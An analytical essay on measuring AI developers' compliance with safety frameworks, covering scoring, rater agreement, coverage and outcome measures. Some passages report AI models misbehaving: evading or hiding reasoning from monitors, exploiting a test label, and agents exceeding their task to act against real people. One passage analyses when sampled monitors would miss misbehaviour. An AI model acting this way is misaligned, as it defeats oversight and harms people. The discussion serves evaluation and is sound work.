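Fifteen companies made the commitments in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The eight commitments cover red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses), sharing information about risks, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-made audio and images, public reporting, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer. Wang and colleagues split them into 30 indicators, using the original wording, and gave each company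 1 or 0 on each. They used only what the companies themselves had published, not press reports or leaks, and published their reasons for every score.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. All sixteen companies described what their models could do, which also helps to market them, but none earned the point for helping citizens to understand the technology.

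A company got 0 whenever Wang and colleagues found too little evidence, so a 0 could mean that the company hadn't done what it promised or that it hadn't shown that it had. Salesforce, for instance, said it had run 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no credit for them because it hadn't shown that they covered the required risks. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues accept that some companies may have kept promises without saying so, but think it is fair to judge such prominent public commitments by public evidence.

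This rule matters most for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. A company has good reason not to describe its defences in detail. If every zero on this commitment is treated as unknown, the true average could be anywhere from 17% to 100%. The study therefore shows that companies disclosed very little about their security, but not how good that security was. Some could probably have disclosed more, since for each of the three security indicators at least one company earned the point.

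Some scores may be too high to treat as minimums, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

Companies also got points for commitments that didn't apply to them. The commitment on marking AI-made content had by far the highest average, 92%, but half of the companies made no audio or image models and passed automatically. Anthropic received four of its 24 points this way. Without those four indicators, Anthropic scores 20 out of 26, or 77%, level with Google. Cohere falls from 43% to 35%, below Adobe.

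The same practice explains a discrepancy in the paper. The abstract gives the 17% average for weight security, but the results section gives 22.9%. The higher figure includes three automatic passes for Palantir, which, as far as Wang and colleagues knew, did not develop frontier models. That figure is inconsistent with the overall score they report for Palantir and with their statement that eleven companies scored zero. Leaving Palantir out of the average gives 18%.

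### How far the scorers agreed

Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, producing 480 pairs of scores. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but it looks weaker when measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.

Suppose both researchers awarded points as often as the final scores did, which was 53.3% of the time. They would then agree by chance on about half of the pairs:

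$$p_e = 0.533^2 + 0.467^2 \approx 0.50$$

$$\kappa = \frac{0.756 - 0.502}{1 - 0.502} \approx 0.51$$

If the same researcher was the more generous one in every disagreement, kappa would still be only about 0.54. The most widely used scale labels values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", and "substantial" starts at 0.61, though *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, which used this scale for doctors' readings of scans, describes the categories as arbitrary. A kappa of 0.54 is close to the 0.46 for the Dutch doctors who judged the wording of guidelines.

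The researchers initially disagreed on an average of seven indicators per company. The final scores are probably more reliable than this suggests, because the team discussed every disagreement, but a second team would have to repeat the whole process to confirm it. Until then, small gaps between companies mean little, and only one point separates each of the top four companies from the next. The gap between OpenAI's 25 points and Apple's 4 is far too large for such disagreements to explain.

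Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording and to uncertainty about how commitments applied to particular companies. Anyone scoring a safety framework could calculate kappa separately for vague and precise items. If agreement is poor only on the vague items, the scorer can publish the results for the precise items with more confidence.

### What can distort a ranking

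**Weights.** Few hospitals do equally well on every measure, so Barclay and colleagues warn that changing the weights might give a hospital almost any rank. One American index of patient safety originally gave pressure sores 18 times the weight of hip fractures after surgery, because its weights were based on how common the problems were, not how much harm they did. Equal weights are also a choice. England's health service weighted every question in a patient survey equally because it had no good evidence for any particular weights, including equal ones.

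Scorers can check how much the weights matter by recalculating the scores with other reasonable weights. In the White House study every indicator counts equally, so public reporting, with seven indicators, counts more than three times as much as rewards for reporting flaws, with two. If each of the eight commitments counts equally instead, the average falls from 53% to 49%, and Microsoft overtakes Google, 74% to 72%. OpenAI is still first and Apple last. A tougher test is to give each company the weights that favor it most, within limits that the scorer sets beforehand. If a company still trails its rivals, the choice of weights is unlikely to be the reason.

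When most companies keep most of their commitments, their scores bunch together near 100% (a ceiling effect), and minor differences decide their rank. Easy commitments make this worse. Suppose company A keeps all 18 of its easy commitments and two of its four hard ones, while company B keeps all four of its easy commitments and three of its four hard ones. A scores 91% and B scores 88%, but on the hard commitments alone, A scores 50% and B scores 75%.

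One check is to leave out the kinds of commitment that every company kept and see whether the ranking changes. Another is to change one result at a time, from kept to broken or the reverse. With 12 commitments due, each result changes a company's score by about eight points. *Ranking hospital performance based on individual indicators* similarly criticizes hospital league tables for ignoring natural variation in the ranks. In simulations cited by Barclay and colleagues, about 30% of American hospitals would change their star rating from one year to the next by chance alone. If changing one result reorders the companies, putting them in broad groups is better than ranking them.

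Once companies know what earns points, they can work on raising their scores instead of improving their safeguards. Barclay and colleagues fear that hospitals will concentrate on the diseases that ratings cover and neglect the others. An AI company may be able to earn points just by publishing the right paragraph. In the White House study, all sixteen companies earned a point for belonging to a government consortium on AI safety, regardless of what they did there.

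A researcher can check whether a company's publications inflate its score by scoring the company twice, once on all the evidence and once without anything it wrote for the public. The second score would still count internal logs and outsiders' own tests. If it is much lower than the first, with unknown items left out of both, the publications may be inflating the first score. The researcher can also publish the detailed criteria for only some of the commitments, chosen at random, and keep the rest private until the scores are out. A company that does clearly better on the published criteria has probably been preparing for the test.

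## Measuring reach and depth together

A fidelity score describes one company. To judge what safety frameworks do for the public, a researcher also needs to know how many developers have a framework, how much of each developer's activity it covers, and how long each developer maintains it. A company might keep 90% of its commitments by any of the usual formulas, but this protects few people if it applies them to a tenth of its models, or if most of the danger comes from companies without a framework.

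### Five factors that multiply

Public health researchers faced this problem when evaluating programmes to help people stop smoking or eat better. Trials tended to favour intensive programmes that worked well for a few volunteers over cheaper ones that might have helped many more people. In *Evaluating the public health impact of health promotion interventions* (1999), Russell Glasgow, Thomas Vogt and Shawn Boles proposed RE-AIM, a method that measures reach, efficacy, adoption, implementation and maintenance.

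| Dimension | In public health | For safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Share of the intended people who take part, and how they differ from the rest | Share of an adopter's models and uses that its framework covers |
| Effectiveness (at first "efficacy") | How much the programme changes outcomes, for better or worse | How much harm a fully applied framework prevents |
| Adoption | Share of clinics, schools or workplaces that offer it | Share of developers that have a framework |
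| Implementation | How closely staff deliver it as designed | Fidelity |
| Maintenance | Whether the programme and its benefits last | Whether the company still applies the framework years later |

Each dimension runs from 0 to 1, and the impact on the whole population depends on their product:

$$\text{Impact} = R \times E \times A \times I \times M$$

Suppose 60% of developers adopt a framework, and it covers 80% of the use of their models. They carry out 75% of it, and it is in place for 90% of the year. Fully applied, it would prevent half of the harm. The product is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.16, so the framework prevents only about 16% of the harm, although none of the five figures looks bad by itself.

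The multiplication is only a rough guide because it assumes that harm is spread evenly across developers and uses, and that three quarters of the work brings three quarters of the benefit, even though some commitments achieve little without others. People who volunteer for health programmes are often healthier than those who don't, so RE-AIM measures who takes part as well as how many. If the 40% of developers without a framework cause more than 40% of the harm, the 16% figure is too high.

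*Outcomes for Implementation Research* (2011), by Enola Proctor and colleagues, lists eight outcomes that researchers can measure before they know whether patients benefit. One of them, *penetration*, is how far a practice has spread within an organisation and its parts. A hospital that uses a new stroke procedure on only one ward out of five has adopted it with low penetration. Another, *sustainability*, is how far the organisation keeps the practice as part of its normal operations. Sustainability needs careful handling when applied to safety frameworks, because a company can keep a document called a safety framework for years while removing much of what was in it.

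### The choice of denominator

Twenty companies have signed the Seoul commitments. METR counted twelve with a published framework in December 2025, so the share of signatories with one was at least 60%. Evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026 for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) shows that two of the other eight, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), still had none, so the share was at most 90%.

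The Institute chose nine companies as the leading developers. Five of them (56%) have published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The other four are Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, so a count of signatories leaves them out. Such a count is a reasonable way to check who kept a promise, but a poor way to measure how much of the industry's most capable work a framework covers, because a company can avoid being counted by not signing.

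Counting something other than companies can change the answer much more. Imagine an industry of ten developers, four of which have frameworks.

| Denominator | With a framework | Share | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 4 of 10 | 40% | How far the practice has spread |
| Models | 12 of 60 | 20% | How many models nobody has promised to assess |
| Users | 900 million of 1 billion | 90% | Harms that grow with use, such as fraud |
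| Training compute | 75 of 100 units | 75% | A rough guide to where the most capable models come from |

An industry group could say that frameworks cover 90% of users, a critic could say that four in five models have no framework, and both would be right. Neither figure measures how dangerous the uncovered models are. If most of those 48 models are small translation tools, it hardly matters that frameworks cover only 20% of models.

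For severe risks, the most relevant denominator is probably the developers, or models, above some level of capability. The researcher has to draw that line before looking at who has a framework, for example by including every developer whose best model scores within a set distance of the leader on a chosen group of tests. Training compute is a worse measure, despite being a single number, because better training methods let a developer reach the same capability with less of it, and companies often keep the figure private. User counts miss people who download a model's weights and run their own copies. The developer can't monitor those copies either, so a framework that relies on monitoring covers these models only until release.

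### Reach inside a company

Counting only the big launches is the simplest way to overstate penetration within a company. Many frameworks require new tests for a new model or a large improvement, and the company decides which updates qualify, as Google did with Deep Think. A researcher can instead list every version that anyone could use during the year, including updates, and calculate the share that went through the process. Versions the company judged too minor to test should stay on the list, marked with that reason.

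Companies also use models that they haven't released. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discusses unreleased models and describes the company's review before it starts using a model internally. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) explains that one of these models, known only as Model 2, is somewhat more capable than Anthropic's best released model and is for internal use only. Its internal review was much shorter than a review before public release. The review consisted mostly of discussions among the main people involved, and its evidence came largely from earlier versions of the model. Anthropic did begin with a limited trial in places where it had better controls. The review process therefore reached this model, but in less depth, which a yes-or-no record of reviews would miss.

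Anthropic's internal monitoring is also partial. By the same account, one automated monitor checks the longer reasoning of the most common AI agents for most internal users. Another checks a 25% sample of exchanges in which the most common coding agents might do something consequential. For other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, the sample is 0.2%. thezvi quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that its monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees".

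How much a sample matters depends on how often the model misbehaves. If a monitor reads a random share $s$ of a model's actions and recognises every bad one it reads, its chance of catching at least one of $n$ bad actions is

$$1 - (1 - s)^n$$

Monitoring a random 25% of traffic gives a 25% chance of sampling a single bad action and a 94% chance of sampling at least one of ten. With a 0.2% sample, the chance is only 2% even for ten. A 25% sample may therefore be enough to detect repeated misconduct, though it would miss most one-off acts. Real monitors also overlook some of the bad actions in the traffic they read, and a model that could predict which traffic goes unread might misbehave only there.

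Customised models are harder to classify because further training on a customer's own data may weaken the refusals the developer trained into the model. Developers may also relax safeguards deliberately. In October 2024, Anthropic described plans for a tiered system in which partners could use models with adjusted safeguards for purposes such as safety testing, after the company vetted their trustworthiness and the benefits of the work. If a framework provides for such exemptions, a scorer should count an exempted partner as covered if the company did the vetting and as a gap if it did not.

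Staff and contractors often reach a model through separate systems, such as research clusters or platforms where paid workers rate its answers, and a filter in the public product doesn't automatically run there. The best evidence is an inventory of every route by which a person or program can send the model a prompt, with the safeguards active on each. Suppose a promised filter runs on four of a company's five routes, and the fifth carries 2% of the traffic. The filter covers 80% of routes and 98% of traffic. That would be very good coverage for spam, but a single conversation on the fifth route might be enough to get instructions for making a weapon, so who can use that route and who checked them matter more than the percentages.

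### When one developer is enough

The same problem arises between companies. Suppose scammers use the models of ten developers, and each developer's models help them defraud 1,000 people a year. If three developers each halve this harm, the total falls from 10,000 victims to 8,500, or by 15%. If all ten each cut it by a fifth, the total falls to 8,000, or by 20%. These percentages are also the average cuts across developers. Harms like these add up, so an average describes them well.

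Now suppose that each developer instead has a 2% chance per year of causing a disaster, independently of the others. What matters is the chance that at least one of them does:

$$P = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{10}(1 - p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the yearly chance for developer $i$.

| What the developers do | Calculation | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − 0.98¹⁰ | 18.3% |
| Three halve their risk | 1 − 0.98⁷ × 0.99³ | 15.8% |
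| All ten cut their risk by a fifth | 1 − 0.984¹⁰ | 14.9% |
| Three remove their risk entirely | 1 − 0.98⁷ | 13.2% |

A modest improvement at all ten companies lowers the overall risk more than a larger improvement at only three, unless those three cut their own risk by more than about two thirds. Even if the three became perfectly safe, the overall risk would still be 13.2%, because the other seven would not have changed.

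The average is only slightly misleading in this example because all ten developers start with the same risk, but it becomes badly misleading when their risks differ. If nine developers each have a yearly risk of 0.5% and the tenth has a risk of 15%, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 18.7%. If the nine eliminate their risk, frameworks work perfectly at 90% of companies, but the chance falls only to 15%. If instead the tenth halves its risk and the others do nothing, the chance falls to 11.6%.

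The weakest developer matters even more when an attacker can choose between them. Suppose each of ten models has a 30% chance of giving a determined attacker the help he wants. If he tries them all, he has a 97% chance of getting it from at least one. If nine developers reduce that chance to 3% for their models, the average falls by 81%, from 30% to 5.7%, but the attacker still has a 47% chance of success.

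These calculations treat the developers as independent, and they may not be. If the same trick defeats every developer's safeguards, disasters will tend to happen together. The chance of at least one would then be lower than 18.3%, and a fix that all the developers shared would be worth more than the table suggests.

The benefit also depends on how long the reduction in risk lasts. If ten developers each have a 2% yearly risk of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster over five years is 64%. If all ten cut their risk by a fifth for all five years, that chance falls to 55%. If the reduction lasts only one year, it falls only to 62%.

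Researchers can't yet do this calculation with real data because nobody has reliable figures for any developer's chance of causing a disaster. But it still shows that a report giving an industry average should also give the lowest score, name the capable developers that have no framework, and say how many companies could score badly without the average revealing it.

### What seven experts made of nine companies

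The AI Safety Index for summer 2026 comes close to measuring both reach and depth across the industry. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, collected evidence about nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence came from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven AI researchers and governance experts then graded each company from A+ to F in each area.

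Two of the six areas directly concern safety frameworks. One covers the frameworks' provisions for identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. The other, risk assessment, covers the companies' own tests and the access they give outside testers. This area is limited to "implemented assessments, not stated commitments", so it gives some idea of depth.

| Company | Published framework | Framework grade | Risk assessment grade | Overall |
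|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | Yes | C- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | No | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | Yes | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F | F |
| Mistral | No | F | F | F |

On the Future of Life Institute's scale, where an A is worth 4 and a C is worth 2, the nine framework grades average about 1.2, or a D. If the four best companies rose to an A, the average would become a C even if the other five did not change. Those five include xAI and every company without a framework. The Institute considers xAI's thresholds effectively non-binding because no procedure connects them to release decisions.

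The Institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The clearest case is version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, which dropped the company's general promise to pause. All four companies still have frameworks, so a count of adopters would show no change, even though what RE-AIM calls maintenance has got worse.

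Expert graders can weigh evidence that a checklist would miss, such as whether a test was difficult enough to be informative, but their grades are hard to check. Each reviewer chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how closely the seven reviewers agreed. Z.ai and Alibaba got a D- for safety frameworks although neither had published one, which the Institute attributes largely to the Chinese regulatory environment. A low passing grade for frameworks is therefore not evidence that a company has one.

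Small differences in score can also change a letter grade. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, but its score of 2.28 is only 0.02 below the C+ boundary. If all seven reviewers graded all six areas and every grade counted equally, raising about three of the 42 grades by one step would have kept OpenAI at C+. The gap between Anthropic's 2.66 and Mistral's 0.33 is much more reliable.

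Some indicators give companies credit for cooperating with the Institute itself, by answering its survey or endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that it organised. Four companies didn't answer the survey, so part of their low grades may reflect missing evidence rather than worse practice. The panel includes the founder of Encode, the advocacy group whose lawyer has criticised both OpenAI's and Anthropic's compliance. None of this makes the grades wrong, but a researcher should treat them as informed opinion and check the published evidence for any particular commitment.

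### Knowing a framework, using it and gaining from it

Staff can also apply a framework widely and conscientiously without making anything safer. In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) tried to find where the benefit is lost. They studied the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023 for any organisation that builds or uses AI. Many organisations know about the framework, but earlier research suggests that fewer have seriously adopted it.

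Simons and Broniatowski had a language model, GPT-5.5, play four employees of a consumer lender: a top executive, the executive of a business line, a middle manager and the person responsible for the AI system. In each scenario, the employee had to apply the framework to either a conventional model that scores loan risk or a chatbot-style assistant that helps staff assess applications. Each scenario also involved one of three problems: a borderline rejection with a weak justification, an apparent disparity in lending to a protected group, or staff who had drifted into relying on the system too much. GPT-5.5 gave five answers for each of the 24 combinations of role, system and problem, and a language model scored the 120 answers against a fixed set of criteria.

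| What the answer achieved | Answers (of 120) |
|---|---|
| Understood the problem from the assigned role | 120 |
| Turned the framework into work that the role could do | 120 |
| Improved the organisation's ability to notice, decide or correct | 57 |
| Plausibly made harm less likely or less severe | 22 |

Knowing and using the framework were easy. The big loss came when the work had to influence someone with the power to act. All 30 answers from the top executive improved the organisation's ability to govern the system, compared with 18 from the line executive, six from the middle manager and three from the system's owner. Simons and Broniatowski attribute the difference to authority rather than better reasoning. The executives could stop using a system or pay for a correction, whereas the people closest to it could produce reports and controls but often couldn't make anyone act on them.

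The type of system made little difference to that step but a large difference to the next. Answers about the scoring model plausibly reduced risk in 17 cases out of 60, and answers about the assistant in five. A scoring model has thresholds and error rates that a manager can adjust. The assistant's risks came from how employees used it, which was harder to observe and correct. When staff had gradually come to rely on the assistant too much, none of the 20 answers was judged to reduce risk, even though most had identified the right problem.

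An AI developer could run every promised test and write every report while the people who decide on releases never see the results. A researcher can detect this by tracing each worrying test result through the company to find out who received it, whether that person could delay the model, what they decided, and what changed afterwards. A company that completes all its tests but can't show that a result ever altered a decision has high fidelity on the testing items and, so far, no visible gain from them. Because there may have been no result that called for a change, this method is more informative at a company that has had some bad results.

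The study has serious limits, most of which Simons and Broniatowski state themselves. They simulated employees instead of observing real ones, covered a single industry with two stylised systems, and used a scoring method that nobody has validated. Real employees probably know less about the framework, and about who decides what, than the simulated ones did, so the perfect scores at the top of the table are likely too generous. Part of the pattern also follows from the scoring rules. An answer got full credit for improving governance only if it connected the work to someone with authority, which executives have by definition, and the criteria treated lower risk as coming after better governance. The figures of 57 and 22 therefore do not estimate how many organisations benefit from the framework. Simons and Broniatowski propose repeating the exercise with real teams and several scorers, in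 organisations whose governance ranges from weak to strong.

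## Choosing outcomes that show whether a framework helps

Developers write safety frameworks to prevent severe harm, but researchers can rarely measure that harm directly. Severe accidents and attacks are uncommon, and outsiders may never hear of the ones a safeguard stopped. Most studies will have to measure something earlier, such as whether a test was completed or whether a safeguard resists attack, and then argue that it leads to less harm.

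### From a written commitment to less harm

A framework reduces harm only through a chain of events. The developer commits to testing a model, runs the test, bases a decision on the result, and puts a safeguard in place. The safeguard prevents some incidents, a few of which would have caused severe harm.

| Step | What a researcher can measure | Main weakness as a sign of less harm |
|---|---|---|
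| Commitment | Number of firm, checkable promises | The company may not act on them |
| Evaluation | Tests finished before release | The test may be poor, or nobody may use the result |
| Decision | Releases delayed or restricted | Companies also delay releases for other reasons |
| Safeguard | Effort that outside testers need to get round it | Attackers may switch to another model |
| Incidents | Security breaches, reported incidents, confirmed misuse | Counts depend on how hard people look |
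| Severe harm | Deaths, injuries, financial losses | Too rare to compare |

An outsider can follow about two thirds of this chain for GPT-6 Astra. Under OpenAI's framework, a model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that experts had the model attack a browser and an operating system in a laboratory, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version of the browser that lacked some of its usual protections, and 12 hours later it broke into the official release. Breaking into the operating system took it at most 12 hours. OpenAI rated the model Critical, paused internal work that did not meet its new safeguards, and began offering the most sensitive cyber abilities to vetted users in stages. Four private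 firms tested the safeguards and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

A document published on release day can't show how many attacks the safeguards later prevented. Some of the safeguards would probably have existed without the framework. OpenAI says the framework required safeguards even for internal use of Astra, but the company had already tightened its controls after the Hugging Face breach, before it determined that Astra might reach the Critical level.

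### Tests, delays and breaches

Although finished evaluations are easy to count, it is more useful to count only those whose results could have changed a decision. A developer may learn very little from a finished test. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to find the one protein in each group of five that would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Some early versions of the model worked this out from a label in the test software that included the phrase "single_true". On a cybersecurity test, Astra got a perfect score even at its lowest effort setting, and OpenAI warns that the model may have benefited from having seen old vulnerabilities in training. Both tests would still count fully toward a total of finished evaluations.

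A delayed or restricted release is better evidence, because it shows that someone with authority acted. But the number of delays is hard to interpret, because a disorganised company may delay releases often, while one that prepares its safeguards early may never need to. Anthropic's pause on general releases in November 2026 was a major restriction, yet its current framework left that decision to the company's discretion. Researchers should therefore count only delays they can trace to a dated test result and a written trigger, and list the results that should have caused a delay but didn't.

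Security breaches and confirmed misuse are closer to actual harm, but outsiders see few of them. A company may not notice that someone has stolen its model weights, and may have reasons to keep quiet if it does. California's incident-reporting rules only partly solve this problem, because a theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. Misuse is even harder to see when people run downloaded models on their own computers. Confirmed misuse of one company's model can also fall because attackers have moved to a competitor's, which leaves the public no safer.

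### How hard safeguards are to break

Outside testers can measure the strength of a safeguard without waiting for harm to occur. At the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, experts pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many kinds of harmful request. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024–2025. On requests related to biological weapons, the experts needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system's safeguards and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to break the later system's.

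This is a large change, but it comes from only two systems. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes it as an improvement between model generations, but the Institute doesn't name the systems or say that one company made both. The first attack was also quick partly because it used a publicly known weakness. The experts still succeeded both times, as they had with every system they tested.

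The Institute's other results help narrow down the cause. Safeguards don't seem to improve automatically as models become more capable. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The Institute attributes strong safeguards mostly to the effort and resources companies put into them. It also found much more progress against biological misuse than in other areas.

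That pattern is consistent with frameworks working, because biological weapons are among the risks that developers' thresholds cover most often. Holden Karnofsky also claims that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant without something like its policy. But biology may be easier to defend. The Institute points out that a company can block requests more freely when those requests have few harmless uses. The Institute's testers also help companies find and fix weaknesses, so they may have contributed to the improvement. The evidence supports crediting company effort, but a framework is only one of several things that could have prompted that effort.

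A July 2026 comparison of four developers shows even more clearly that publishing a framework isn't enough. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit research group FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on each developer's model and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or cybersecurity.

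| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; probably above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; probably above $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for all areas; $24 for cybersecurity alone |

All four companies have published frameworks, so adoption can't explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. Differences in the frameworks' content, or in how fully each company carries them out, might explain some of it. Anthropic and OpenAI also had the two best framework grades in the AI Safety Index, but four companies are too few to establish a pattern. FAR.AI used a low-effort attacker and held back some of its attacks, and it says a skilled person could probably find many more jailbreaks. Its failure to break two models doesn't contradict the UK Institute's success in breaking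 every system it tested.

Developers' own measurements are more frequent but harder to trust. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of a gain like this can come from the choice of prompts. For the fixed jailbreak tests in Astra's system card, OpenAI used prompts written to defeat its earlier models, and it says low scores for those models are expected. It also warns that scores in different system cards are generally not comparable because the tests and graders change.

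SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, tested the biological safeguards of the same two models. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. A researcher should report both figures, because a developer can make any model look safer by having it refuse more requests of every kind.

For misuse, the effort outsiders need to break a safeguard is probably the best outcome now available. It is close to the harm, varies between companies, and doesn't depend on the developer's honesty. To make the results comparable, testers should use the same budget and rules each time, include old and newly invented attacks, and test the product that customers use. They would still learn little about the risk of a model misbehaving on its own, or about the security of its weights.

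### Looking harder finds more

A company that starts monitoring its models more closely will usually discover more incidents, even if the models are behaving better. Medical researchers call this surveillance bias. *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) found it in records of blood clots after surgery, using data on nearly a million operations at 2,786 American hospitals.

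Large hospitals with many accreditations gave treatment to prevent clots 95.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% at hospitals that scored low on these signs of quality. Yet the large, accredited hospitals recorded more clots, 6.4 per 1,000 patients compared with 4.8. The most likely explanation is that some hospitals looked for clots more often.

| Hospitals | Scans per 1,000 patients | Recorded clots per 1,000 patients |
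|---|---|---|
| Quarter that scanned least | 32 | 5.0 |
| Quarter that scanned most | 167 | 13.5 |

Bilimoria and colleagues adjusted the clot rates for patients' risk, but some hospitals may still have scanned more because their patients had more symptoms. That doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the hospitals that scanned most recorded about one clot for every 12 scans, compared with one for every six at those that scanned least. One would expect this difference if the hospitals that scanned most were also scanning patients with less obvious signs of a clot. The direct link between prevention and recorded clots was weak, explaining only about 4% of the variation. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that scanning raises the number of recorded clots than that hospitals with better prevention have worse figures.

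Closer monitoring can find more problems, but they don't all matter equally. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, a review of studies of patients with serious head injuries, reports clots in 5.5% of patients when doctors scanned only those with a clinical reason. The figure was 15.1% in a study that scanned patients routinely on day seven, and 20.7% in one that scanned them twice a week. But routine scanning did not reduce the number of clots that reached the lungs, which are more dangerous. An AI company that improves its monitoring may similarly report many more incidents, most of them minor.

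Suppose a framework halves a company's actual incidents from 40 a year to 20, and also improves monitoring, so that staff notice 75% of incidents instead of 25%. The number they report rises from 10 to 15. Anyone who sees only the reports will think the framework has made things worse.

The number of incidents reported under the new state laws depends partly on how closely developers monitor their models, because a developer can report only what it knows about. California requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and New York's RAISE Act sets a limit of 72 hours. California's definition includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A developer that hardly monitors its models is unlikely to discover this, so the most careful company could easily file the most reports.

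Outsiders won't be able to correct for this by comparing companies, because California's yearly public summary, due from 2027, will combine the reports and omit developers' names. Singer and colleagues, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, add that the state still has to decide how to triage the reports it receives. If it later changes its triage method, the number of recorded serious incidents could change even if companies' behavior doesn't.

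More testing can also cause incidents. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a cyber test in which AI agents went well beyond their task and used their internet access to act against real people. It was one of several such incidents across the sector. A framework that requires more tests of this kind could increase both the true number of incidents and the number that people notice.

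One remedy is to compare models on the same kind of work with the same monitoring, so that extra monitoring isn't counted as extra misconduct. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was also less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to try. Some of the drop may therefore reflect misbehaviour that the monitors missed, although OpenAI's other tests also suggest that Astra breaks fewer rules.

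When no such test is possible, researchers should publish the amount of monitoring alongside the number of incidents, and record who discovered each incident. They should also count severe incidents separately, because a death or a major theft is more likely to come to light even when a company does little monitoring.

Public databases depend on journalists and volunteers as well as companies, and an entry can result from a company's openness about risk. OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) is an incident monitor entry about the release of Astra, which had caused no reported harm. The entry belongs there because the monitor covers hazards as well as incidents, but a researcher who used the number of entries to measure harm would be counting a warning as harm.

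Sorting entries by severity is of limited help because severity is hard to rate consistently. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated the harm in ten incidents. Their agreement was only 0.31 on a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Several of the language models MIT uses to classify incidents matched the experts' consensus at least as well as the experts had matched each other, but that is a low standard given how little the experts agreed. Definite criteria, such as a death or a loss above a fixed amount, would probably produce more consistent counts than a general scale of harm.

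### When good practice does not predict good results

Even where researchers can count outcomes well, following the recommended steps may not predict them. A 2007 study by Gregg Fonarow and colleagues examined whether 5,791 heart-failure patients at 91 American hospitals had received five kinds of care covered by official quality measures, including written discharge instructions, a test of heart function and advice on quitting smoking. None of the five was significantly associated with a lower risk of death in the first 60 to 90 days after discharge. Only one, prescribing a particular type of heart drug, was associated with a lower combined risk of death or return to hospital.

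The other four may still be useful. Some may take longer to help, and a record that a nurse gave advice doesn't show that the patient understood it. But beta-blockers, which were not on the official list at the time, were strongly associated with survival and predicted it better than anything on the list. An AI framework could similarly include twenty commitments about reports and meetings but omit the control that would stop an attack.

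Fixsen (2025), in *Fidelity, not adaptation, is essential for implementation*, sets a much more demanding standard, arguing that a good measure of fidelity should correlate with outcomes at 0.70 or higher, enough to explain about half of the variation in them. If the correlation is lower, researchers may have misidentified the essential components, measured them badly, or chosen components that don't work well enough.

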